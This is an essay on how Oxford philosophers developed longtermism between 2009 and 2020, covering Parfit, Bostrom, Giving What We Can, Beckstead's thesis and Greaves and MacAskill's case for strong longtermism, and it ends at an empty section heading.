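# Oxford philosophy and the making of longtermism, 2009–2020

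## The Oxford background: Parfit, existential risk and a pledge to give

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better should be one of the main moral priorities of people alive today. A small group of philosophers, most of them at the University of Oxford, worked out the arguments for it between 2009 and 2020. The main figures were Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Hilary Greaves and Nick Beckstead, who took his doctorate at Rutgers University but belonged to the same circle. They built on the work of Derek Parfit and of Nick Bostrom, who helped turn human extinction into a subject for academic research. In *Derek Parfit*, Dancy (2020) counts Parfit among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. MacAskill and Ord began using the word "longtermism" only in the late 2010s, when most of the ideas already existed.

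The arguments rely on expected value, which in decision theory is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 lives, so by this measure it beats an attempt that is certain to save five.

They also face an old dispute about people who do not exist yet and may never exist. Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, regardless of who has it or when. Suppose one world has a billion people with 100 units of well-being each, and another has two billion with 60 each. The totals are 100 billion and 120 billion, so a total utilitarian prefers the second world, even though each person in it has less well-being. On a person-affecting view, creating people with good lives is not good in itself, or counts for less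 than benefiting people who exist anyway. Suppose a couple can afford either to treat their daughter's illness or to raise a second child, who would be happy. On a person-affecting view, they have a strong reason to pay for the treatment, but the second child's happiness gives them little or no reason to have that child.

### Parfit on extinction and distance in time

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few people dispute that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

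Most people are right if the measure is the number of deaths. The world had about 4.8 billion inhabitants in 1984, so the 99% war would have killed some 4.75 billion of them, and killing the survivors as well would have added only 48 million. Parfit was considering how much of civilisation's possible history would be lost. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, he wrote, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If the whole of that possible history were a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. The 100% war would end this history, which the survivors of the 99% war could eventually resume.

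By a rough calculation (not Parfit's), if the 48 million survivors only replaced themselves and each person lived 80 years, about 600 trillion people would live over a billion years. Humanity might well die out sooner, but even a one-in-a-hundred chance of lasting that long gives an expected 6 trillion lives, more than a thousand times the death toll of the 99% war.

A total utilitarian will accept this at once. Parfit thought that people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care instead about science, art and moral progress, should accept it too. The highest achievements of those kinds would come in future centuries, and extinction would prevent them. So the argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism. It is less convincing on a strict person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On that view, the empty billion years are no loss,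 because nobody would exist to suffer it, and the two wars differ only by the last 48 million deaths.

Parfit argued against the strict view with the case of a community that uses up its resources. Life is slightly better for three centuries than it would have been under conservation, then much worse for many centuries. The choice affects who marries whom and when they have children, so after three centuries nobody alive would have existed if the community had conserved. These later people have lives worth living, and the policy has harmed none of them. Yet there is surely some moral reason against it. Parfit concluded that a choice can have bad effects without being bad for anyone.

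That is not enough to support the extinction argument, though. The case shows that it matters how well future people live if there will be future people either way, but it leaves open whether it would be bad for there to be none. Parfit looked for a general theory that would settle both questions, which he called Theory X, and admitted that he had not found it. He rejected total utilitarianism because it implies what he named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any ten billion people with superb lives, there is some enormous population, with lives barely worth living, whose existence would be better.

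Someone who counts future people might still give them less weight the later they live. Economists often apply a social discount rate, which reduces the weight of an effect by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. At a rate of 5% a year, that injury counts 1/1.05¹⁰⁰ as much as the same injury today, or about 1/131, even though it hurts just as much. Parfit himself illustrated the arithmetic with nuclear waste: at 5%, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. He granted that remote effects are usually harder to predict, but found the link between remoteness and uncertainty too rough to justify a fixed yearly rate. He thought distance in time mattered no more than distance in space. If a man shoots an arrow into a far-off wood and wounds a stranger, the distance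 does not excuse him.

Moral philosophers broadly agree with Parfit here. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that they may agree because they have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. A parent has a reason to favour her own child that a stranger lacks, and perhaps a generation has a similar reason to favour those close to it. Parfit had already objected that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may buy her own child the better present, but she may not leave glass where someone else's child will tread on it. This reply works well for harms from broken glass or nuclear waste, but it is less clear that it works for people who would never be born, since nobody has injured them.

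In *On What Matters* (2011) Parfit added that we live during the "hinge of history". He wrote that science and technology had never changed the world so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If humanity acted wisely for the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. Longtermists need a claim like this because the far future could be immensely valuable even if people alive now could do little about it. But Parfit's remarks are brief, and he asserted the point more than he argued for it.

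### Existential risk

In a 2002 article, Bostrom extended the concern beyond extinction by defining an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. This definition includes a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it, but excludes Parfit's war that kills 99% of people if the survivors recover.

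Bostrom paired the definition with a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" contains the reasoning behind it. Suppose a civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A delay of ten million years in getting there would reduce the expected total by 1%, and so would one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept enormous delays for slightly greater safety. Anyone who follows maxipok ignores the difference between a decent future and a wonderful one, a drastic simplification that Bostrom offered as a rule of thumb.

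He got an institute for such questions in 2005. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and that a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. The Future of Humanity Institute worked at first mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, and secondarily on catastrophic risks. Much of its agenda shifted to artificial intelligence in the 2010s. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with the university, which had frozen its hiring in 2020.

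### A promise about poverty

These philosophers knew one another well. Parfit and John Broome, another Oxford moral philosopher, supervised Ord's doctorate, and Broome later co-supervised MacAskill's. Bostrom lodged in Parfit's house. Ord became a research associate at Bostrom's institute in 2006. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) thanked Parfit, Broome, Bostrom and Ord for their comments and MacAskill for reading every chapter.

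Yet the first organisation to come out of this circle was set up to fight poverty in the developing world. In November 2009 Ord launched Giving What We Can with MacAskill and Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, then a doctor in training. Its 23 founding members promised to give at least 10% of their income to that cause for the rest of their working lives.

The University of Oxford's *Giving What We Can*, an account from about 2013 of the group's influence, traces the pledge to Ord's work on consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend on consequences. Ord had come to think that consequentialists should judge long-term commitments before individual acts. If someone never gives, it is hard to say which particular purchase they should have forgone, but much easier to say what is wrong with never giving. Pledging a fixed tenth of income also leaves donors free to spend the rest without guilt.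 Ord then turned to evidence about aid, and argued that donors have a moral duty to look for the charities that achieve the most per pound. By the time of the account, 326 members had pledged more than $130 million.

A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, followed, with a soft launch that MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, dates to February 2011. It gave careers advice (the name is a rough count of the hours in a career), and with it the focus in Oxford widened from charity to how to do good with a whole life. The two groups wanted to hire staff, and needed an umbrella charity to do so. In December 2011 the organisers, including Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead, voted on its name, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won by a clear margin over such rivals as "Big Visions Network". The Centre became a registered charity in 2012. MacAskill recalls that they meant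 it to be a legal entity with no public presence, but "effective altruism" became the name of the movement.

### Was there a turn?

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) calls the interest in existential risk a "dramatic shift" away from the focus on present suffering that had been effective altruism's hallmark. On her account, longtermism displaced the movement's original purpose, while others think existential risk was a concern from the start. The early documents allow a fairly precise answer about which view is right.

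The wording of the pledge favours Crary's view. In July 2011 members promised to fund whatever would most effectively "fight poverty in developing countries". During the first half of 2014 the promise changed to helping people in developing countries "now and in the years to come". From around the end of that year, new members promised to improve the lives of others, wherever they were, with no mention of developing countries. The university's account also describes research on aid and global health and does not mention extinction, though Oxford wrote it to demonstrate practical impact and had good reason to stick to poverty. Ord wrote in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, that he had been slow to turn to the future.

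Other records suggest the opposite. Ord's association with the Future of Humanity Institute began three years before Giving What We Can was founded, and the institute helped the new group with administration and events. In the *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup* of October 2012, Beckstead listed his interests as population ethics and existential risk. A month later MacAskill (2012) reported in *Giving what we can, 80,000 hours, and meta-charity* that, of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, 61% (about sixteen people) intended to donate to reducing poverty and 34% (about nine) to reducing existential risk. The numbers are small and the members were only stating intentions, so the figures are weak evidence. They do show that existential risk was already a large minority interest, and that MacAskill said so in public. In July 2014 GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global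 health, wrote in *The moral value of the far future* (2014) that the idea that most of the people they can help are not yet born was popular among effective altruists.

In the October 2014 debate over the pledge, Hutchinson (2014) made the case in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* for dropping the reference to developing countries. She expected the change to matter mainly to people who wanted to give to animal charities. It would make little difference to those worried about the future, she wrote, because the pledge already covered future people, and some members already thought that averting catastrophes was the best way to help humanity. The pledge did cover future people, but the words "years to come" had been added less than a year earlier. That change came some months before the better-remembered debate and involved far less discussion.

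One commenter feared that the fight against poverty would survive only as an "atavistic facade", kept up by insiders who privately thought other things mattered more. Hutchinson replied that members who gave to the Future of Humanity Institute still cared deeply about extreme poverty, and that Giving What We Can would go on evaluating only poverty charities. Several of the founders had cared about both poverty and the far future from early on, and they did not abandon the first for the second. They built their first public organisation around poverty, then gave the future a more open and central place over the following years. Crary is right that the emphasis moved, but "shift" suggests a more abrupt change than the record supports.

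Crary's main objection doesn't depend on the dates. She thinks that effective altruists and longtermists both add up well-being from an abstract standpoint, from which they cannot see the unjust social structures that produce so much suffering. Going back to a focus on poverty would not fix that. Some effective altruists answer that nothing in principle stops them from assessing social movements or using the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory. Crary replies that the abstract standpoint itself gets in the way, because understanding an injustice requires knowing its history and the people who live under it.

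Crary uses climate change as her test case. Ord and MacAskill rank it below artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to end humanity, and Crary argues that this makes deaths already under way look minor. A longtermist can respond that those deaths count in full but that the larger number of future lives at stake outweighs them. This describes the theory fairly, but if the far future outweighs the present in every such comparison, counting people who are suffering now does little to help them.

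Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose writing on poverty inspired the movement, has tried to avoid the choice. He was never hostile to the subject, and an early *EA Handbook* includes a chapter called "Preventing Human Extinction" that he wrote with Beckstead and Matt Wage. In a 2021 article that Crary quotes, Singer argued that if this is, in Parfit's phrase, the hinge of history, then helping people to escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to move things in the right direction, and that if it is not, the help will have done good anyway. This argument resolves the conflict only if ordinary good works affect the far future about as much as work aimed directly at it, and Singer gave no estimate of their effect.

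## Beckstead's 2013 thesis: why the far future might matter most

In May 2013 Beckstead submitted his doctoral thesis, supervised at Rutgers by the moral philosopher Larry Temkin. Several of the Oxford group had commented on it, and Beckstead soon joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as a research fellow. Parfit and Bostrom had each argued briefly that the worst part of extinction would be the loss of the future. Beckstead examined which assumptions this argument needs and whether they are justified.

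Seen from a global perspective, he argued, the most important thing in expectation is to do "what is best (in expectation) for the general trajectory" that our descendants will follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. His argument runs as follows:

1. Humanity may last for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would, in expectation, alter the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
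4. If the future has that much expected value and such actions exist, then the thesis is true.

"Humanity" includes any valuable successors, whether or not they belong to our species. Making the future one millionth better is enough to satisfy the third premise. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) use the first two premises in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* to illustrate how longtermists generally argue from the scale of the future. The conclusion is axiological, meaning it concerns which outcomes are better. Beckstead set aside deontic questions about what people ought to do, such as how much the present generation must sacrifice.

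Beckstead called his arguments "highly speculative" and wrote that he did not have great confidence in the thesis and did not think others should. He was convinced only that it "could well be true" and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

### Four assumptions about value

To put a value on so long a future, Beckstead imagined a computer program that divides history into long periods, say of a century each, scores every period, and combines the scores. He made four assumptions about how this should work:

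- Period Independence: by and large, the value of history depends on how well each period goes, and what one period contributes does not depend on what happens in the others.
- Additionality: a period with "standard good things" in it, such as people with good lives in a well-organised society, is better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
- Temporal Impartiality: the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs.
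- Risk Neutrality: the value of an uncertain prospect is its expected value.

Period Independence is compatible with events in one century causing events in the next. It means that a century of a given quality doesn't add more to the total because it follows a worse one. Someone who prefers a history of steady improvement might disagree. Additionality conflicts with strict person-affecting views, and Temporal Impartiality conflicts with the discounting that Parfit had attacked. Beckstead needed Risk Neutrality because any given project will almost certainly make no difference to humanity's long-term survival.

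The four together are weaker than total utilitarianism, since a period's score can reflect equality or artistic achievement as well as well-being. The four also do not entail the Repugnant Conclusion, which had led Parfit to reject the total view. Broome, for example, has defended a theory that counts only the well-being a person has above some threshold. A century of lives barely worth living scores below zero on that theory, so no number of such centuries would add up to something good.

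### Ten billion expected years

Beckstead started from Parfit's figure of a billion more habitable years on Earth. He thought it would be overconfident to put humanity's chance of lasting that long below 1% or above 99%, and to be conservative he used 1%. If humanity does last that long, he gave at least a further 1% to the possibility that our descendants settle other star systems and survive until the last stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years. The expected duration of civilisation is then at least

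1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years,

or 100 million centuries. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds a millionth of this, which is 10,000 years. For comparison, Beckstead imagined a worldwide triumph that made the present century go twice as well as it otherwise would. That would add one century's worth of value. The cut in risk adds a hundred centuries, so if future centuries are about as good as this one, it is worth 100 times as much.

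Beckstead thought humanity could reduce the risk by this much and probably already had. He cited an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres wide has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth in a given century. Astronomers have since located most of the large asteroids nearby. Governments have also scaled back their nuclear arsenals and set up programmes to detect new diseases.

Almost all of the 10 billion years come from settling space. Suppose we count only the 1% chance of a billion years on Earth (a variation that is not Beckstead's). The expected duration is then 10 million years, and a one-in-a-million cut in risk adds only 10 years, a tenth of what doubling the value of this century would add. The cut would have to be one in 100,000 to match that. The argument therefore works without space settlement only if people can reduce the risk by more than Beckstead assumed.

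A very long future also requires the risk of extinction to become very low and stay there. Beckstead expected this to happen once people lived in many places, since few disasters could reach them all. The philosopher David Thorstad has since challenged such optimism. In the interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead told Muehlhauser that he could have defended his empirical claims more thoroughly, but had held back partly because he feared philosophers would complain that it "isn't philosophy".

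### Ripple effects

The hundredfold advantage reflects only what Beckstead called proximate benefits, the fairly short-run and predictable ones, such as a blind child gaining sight. But the child may also grow up to be more productive, her parents will have more free time, and the people they all affect will affect others in turn. Beckstead thought these ripple effects might be worth far more than the proximate benefit.

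Some actions may speed up development, moving the world faster along its existing path. Beckstead gave a rough calculation to show how much this could matter. Suppose the chance that major nuclear powers go to war with each other in the next century is 1%, that one such war in a hundred turns into a large nuclear exchange, and that one such exchange in a hundred kills everyone. If development ran one year faster, the world would get through the dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, and the chance of the initial war would fall by a hundredth. The risk of extinction would fall by 1% × 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in 100 million, which adds 100 expected years of civilisation. Beckstead granted that someone else might calculate that speeding up progress by a year would lose 100 years instead. He thought only that the effects were unlikely to cancel out.

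Beckstead wrote that nobody knew whether the best way to help the far future was as targeted as deflecting an asteroid or as broad as improving education. His thesis therefore doesn't imply that people should stop doing ordinary good works, and it is compatible with Singer's later suggestion that fighting poverty may serve the future as well as anything else.

Beckstead now found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. This view is startling from a former director of research at Giving What We Can, and his argument gives it little support. If faster development might shorten the future instead of lengthening it, a person's productivity is not yet a reason to save her first.

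### Trajectory changes and the case against maxipok

Beckstead used the term "trajectory change" for a lasting change in how the world develops, and counted the prevention of an existential catastrophe as the extreme case. Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly sped things up, since someone else would have invented it a little later. The US Constitution did change the trajectory, because the particular group of men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it has been hard to alter ever since.

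Beckstead rejected Bostrom's maxipok rule as too narrow because a persistent change in values or political institutions might make the whole future a thousandth or a millionth better without affecting the risk of catastrophe. By his arithmetic, improving the entire future by one millionth is worth the same 10,000 years as cutting extinction risk by one in a million, and it might be easier to do. Future generations can fix many problems themselves, but they may not see a change in their own values as a problem.

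Beckstead said much less about how to bring about such changes. He noted that nobody could have predicted the long-run influence of Jesus's life, and he did not think it useful to guess at specific measures. He thought reducing existential risk was potentially the most attractive option because it works even if we know very little about the future.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, returns to improving the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future it then gets is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. These figures compare complete solutions to the two problems and don't show what an extra year of work on either would achieve. MacAskill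 regards doubts that anyone can make much progress on improving surviving futures as the strongest objection to his view. He concludes only that the two problems have roughly similar priority.

### Should "extra" people count for less?

Most of the thesis defends its assumptions about value. Person-affecting views threaten one of these assumptions, additionality. Beckstead sorted these views by how they treat "extra" people, such as those whose existence depends on our choice. A strict view ignores the good lives of extra people, while a moderate view gives them reduced weight. Many defenders add an asymmetry so that miserable lives always count in full. Without it, a strict view implies that knowingly conceiving a child who will only suffer is not bad for the child.

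Extinction is the hardest case for the strict views. If everyone alive decided not to have children and they all ended up slightly better off, a strict view would imply that there was nothing to regret. Beckstead could not believe this. With the asymmetry, the view has an even stranger implication: if nearly everyone in the future would have an excellent life but a few would have a painful disease that made their lives not worth living, it would be better if nobody existed, because only the lives of those few count.

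Moderate views avoid this because the number of future people is so large, but they face a problem in a case Beckstead called Disease Now or Disease Later. A non-fatal disease will harm either many people now or a greater number in the future, and which future people exist depends on the choice. On a moderate view, it is better to let the disease strike later, even with almost twice as many victims if extra people count for half, or almost twenty times as many if they count for 5%. Giving extra people more weight reduces the problem, but it makes the view almost the same as one that counts everybody equally.

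Counting everybody equally also seems to imply that a philanthropist would do more good by paying couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had than by restoring the sight of ten blind people. The children would gain sight and all the other good things in life. Beckstead admitted that this is hard to accept, but he argued that moral intuitions are often biased and inconsistent, so philosophers should compare theories across many cases instead of discarding one over a single bad result. He judged that equal counting did best overall. Defenders of a strict view can still object to the weight he put on extinction, because they dispute that an empty future is a loss.

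Beckstead added that the far future would remain very important even if extra people counted for only 1% as much. On his minimum figures, though, that weight would cancel the hundredfold advantage, and a one-in-a-million cut in risk would be worth about as much as doubling the value of this century. The far future would still matter most if humanity could reduce the risk by, say, one in a thousand.

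### Does a long future run out of value?

Someone might accept that future people count but think that, after enough good centuries, another adds less value. On this view, total value might approach a cap or keep rising ever more slowly. Both versions conflict with Period Independence.

Beckstead argues against the view that good periods add less value when there have been many before. In his main counterexample, Our Surprising History, world leaders decide to build a system to deflect asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from a now inaccessible region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that a great many of them had wonderful lives. The leaders decide that, with so much value already in the universe, the system matters much less than they had thought. This seems absurd, but it follows from the view Beckstead is rejecting.

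In the thought experiment The Last Colony, civilisation has lasted a billion years and the Sun is about to make the Earth uninhabitable. Our descendants can move to one more planet and survive for another billion years. It seems extremely important that they go, but if the value of future generations is capped and humanity has nearly reached the cap, the move hardly matters. A much higher cap would make the move important, but it would also leave most of the argument for the far future intact. Temkin, who had proposed caps for other values, rejected one for future generations.

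The intuition weakens if the same choice comes after 100 trillion years, when people have already settled much of the galaxy. Another billion years then seems less important, though Period Independence implies that it matters just as much. Beckstead suspected that this judgment reflects a bias towards thinking in proportions. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) had found that people would rather save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. He admitted that more experiments were needed to show whether the same bias affects judgments about the far future. If it does, it may also make the move in The Last Colony seem more important than it is, because that move doubles the length of history.

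### The fanaticism paradox

If each good period adds as much as the one before, there is no limit to how good the future could be. Beckstead saw that this leads to what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance, however small, of an infinitely good outcome is better than any chance of a finitely good one. On this view, the main reason to build low-income housing might be the remote possibility that it eventually leads to something infinitely good.

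*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) developed the problem from a chapter of the thesis. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so she will almost certainly die that night.

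In their terminology, a theory that recommends every swap is reckless, because it recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory advises against at least one swap, which implies that a slight loss of probability can outweigh any increase in the prize. The remaining option is to deny transitivity, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Recklessness about finite prizes leads to fanaticism, because if a tiny chance of an enormously long life is better than a sure thing, the same chance of an endless life must be better too.

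Beckstead wrote in 2013 that he had no solution. He advised people to keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully", relying on expected value where its results are plausible and generally ignoring far-fetched chances of enormous or infinite value. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it leaves unclear which chances are far-fetched, and many people would consider a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity far-fetched.

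A decade later, Beckstead and Thomas still did not choose between timid and reckless theories. Timid theories face the same problem as in Our Surprising History, that the value of helping people here can depend on what happened long ago in distant galaxies. Reckless theories have trouble with a gamble that yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. They rank the gamble above every prize it could yield.

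Others have argued for accepting the reckless option, which Wilkinson calls "fanaticism" even when the prizes are finite. His *In defence of fanaticism* argues that anyone who rejects it must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examined this style of argument along with Beckstead and Thomas's version. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson has since defended the argument's premises against objections from Russell and others.

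*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) partly answers the worry about long shots. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Choosing such an option doesn't require relying on expected value. Because people are already deeply uncertain about how much value the world contains, an action that raises the chance of an astronomically good future by more than about one in a billion can dominate a safer alternative, provided it also has the higher expected value. The defence may fail for probabilities around 10⁻³⁰. Beckstead's figure of one in a million is well above one in a billion, but it was his figure for what humanity could do collectively. A single donor may change the odds by far less than one in a billion, in which case the worry remains.

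## Strong longtermism: the name, the institute and the argument

Beckstead called his claim the "Main Thesis", and for several years the wider view had no name. People who held it usually said they were interested in reducing existential risk. MacAskill thought this was misleading, because someone might want to prevent extinction purely for the sake of people alive today, and someone else might care about the distant future but prefer to work on values or political institutions. While Ord was writing his book on existential risk, he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith started discussions about a better term. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017.

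William MacAskill first defined longtermism as the view that long-run effects are the most important determinant of the value of what we do now. By 2019 he had decided to call that view "strong longtermism" and to use "longtermism" for a particular concern with making the long run go well. He did this partly for tactical reasons, because he expected the milder claim to win wide support and the stronger one to meet resistance. He pointed out that environmentalists claim that protecting the environment is important, not that it always matters most. When he tried to think of philosophies that did put one thing above everything else, he thought of totalitarian Marxism and fascism.

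Ord suggested having no definition of longtermism. Greaves suggested defining it as the view that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on when it occurs, but MacAskill found this too broad, since someone could agree and still think that nobody can affect the far future. In November 2021 MacAskill settled on the current wording, which makes improving the long-term future "*a* key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority. A donor can easily accept the milder view and still give most of her money to the poor, but strong longtermism makes that much harder to justify.

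### The Global Priorities Institute

Greaves and MacAskill developed the strong view at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research institute for philosophy, economics and psychology. The institute, which dates its founding to 2018, aimed to work on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, judged impartially. Its research included population ethics, decision theory, economic growth, animal welfare and artificial intelligence. It also held 20 academic workshops and ran a programme for economists about to start their doctorates.

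Greaves was the institute's founding director from 2017 to 2022, according to The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection she co-edited. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, her successor, Vivalt, credited her with creating a community of philosophers and economists interested in these questions. Many of them were critics of longtermism. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists five works as key objections to longtermism, and four are by the institute's staff: two by Andreas Mogensen and one each by David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after the Future of Humanity Institute.

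### Shivani's $10,000

In September 2019 Greaves and MacAskill released *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as a working paper. Their axiological thesis is that, in a wide class of decisions, the best option is one of a fairly small group whose effects on the very long-run future are best. Their deontic thesis is that the option we ought to choose, in a wide class of decisions, also belongs to such a group. Both theses concern the effects an agent can expect given her evidence, since nobody can know the actual effects. The very long run starts "a surprisingly long time from now", perhaps in 100 or even 1,000 years.

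Their test case was Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who wants to improve the world as much as possible and doesn't mind how. To compare two ways of spending the money, they wrote the difference in expected value as

t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL.

Here t is the length of the short run and T is the length of the whole future. ΔS is the average difference between the two options per year of the short run, and ΔL is the average difference per year after that. Suppose one option does 1 unit of good a year for a century and then nothing, while the other does nothing for a century and then 0.0001 units a year for 10 million years. The totals are 100 and 1,000, so the second option is better, although its effect in any one year would be too small to notice.

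Greaves and MacAskill, like Beckstead, assumed a 1% chance that civilisation lasts another billion years. That gives an expected future of 10 million years, or 100,000 centuries. At 10 billion people per century, the expected number of future people is 10¹⁵, or a quadrillion. A project aimed at the far future therefore does more good than the best short-run project if its average yearly benefit there is more than 1/100,000 of the short-run project's yearly benefit this century.

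An action may fail to meet even this low bar if its effects fade quickly. Greaves and MacAskill called this the washing-out hypothesis and considered it the most serious objection to their axiological thesis. They agreed that it is true of trivial choices, such as whether to click one's fingers. In a talk, *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves granted that longtermism is false of any choice in which no option has predictable effects on the far future. But Shivani can look for options whose effects last.

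To find them, she needs what the paper calls attractor states, conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world will soon settle into one of two such states, and one is much better than the other, then even a small change in the odds has lasting expected effects. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. A world government might be another, because it would have no rival states to force it to change and could use surveillance to prevent revolts. Advanced AI systems could also persist indefinitely by copying themselves, and their goals might shape the future for as long as they lasted.

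The AI example has the most striking numbers. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, or one in 100,000, and that smaller gifts would have proportionate effects. Shivani's $10,000 is one 100,000th of $1 billion, so it cuts the probability by one in 10 billion. Multiplied by 10¹⁵ future lives, that reduction is worth 100,000 lives. The same money spent on malaria nets, at $3,500 per life saved, would save about three. Greaves and MacAskill also calculated a figure of 100 lives for an example about world government, assuming a 1% chance that one forms this century and small chances of permanently improving it.

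These margins explain why the thesis is about a small group of options. Suppose the option that is best for the far future gains 10 units there and does no net harm in the short run, while no option gains more than 1 unit in that period. Any option that gains less than 9 units in the far future then totals less than 10, so it can't be the best overall. The best option overall must be among those that achieve at least nine-tenths of the possible far-future gain.

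### What changed in 2021

Greaves and MacAskill revised *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in June 2021 and narrowed its scope. The revised axiological thesis covers "the most important decision situations facing agents today", meaning how a society or an individual spends money that can go to any cause, and how people choose careers. The thesis is that in these situations, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and most of its benefits come in the far future. The revised paper renamed attractor states "persistent states", dropped the examples of climate change and of speeding up progress, and relied on preventing extinction and shaping advanced AI to make its argument.

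The estimate of the number of future people rose a billionfold, to 10²⁴. This figure depends on a small chance that humanity settles space or that conscious digital beings exist in huge numbers. Greaves and MacAskill knew that some readers would distrust an argument based on such chances, so they added a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which assumes a million years on Earth at 10 billion people per century. The table shows how many lives each $100 would save or add, on average.

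| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The asteroid estimate has the best evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century at one in 150 million, and assumed that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion, and they assumed that a warning would let humanity reduce the risk by 5%. NASA's earlier survey was much more cost-effective, at 0.05 lives per $100 even on the restricted estimate, but it has already been done. For pandemics, they used an extinction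 risk of about one in 22,000 over the century and assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce it by 1%.

On the restricted estimate, nets are far more cost-effective than asteroid detection and slightly more cost-effective than pandemic work. Only AI safety still does better than nets, by a factor of 4,000. The AI safety estimate multiplies a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century by a 1% reduction in that chance for $1 billion, which gives the same 0.001% that the 2019 paper had simply assumed. The 0.1% is well below what most surveyed experts have said, but the 1% is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgment, and they acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

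They can reply that the margin leaves plenty of room for error. Even with 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety would match bed nets if $1 billion reduced the risk by one in 400 million. It is hard to be confident that the true effect is smaller than that, but it is also hard to say how anyone would measure it. Money spent on AI safety might also do harm, in which case the large margin would not help.

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included the paper in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection with chapters by both supporters and critics. The paper's main claim has stayed the same since the revision. Another chapter, Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, quotes a 2023 version that keeps the 2021 wording: "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today".

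### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

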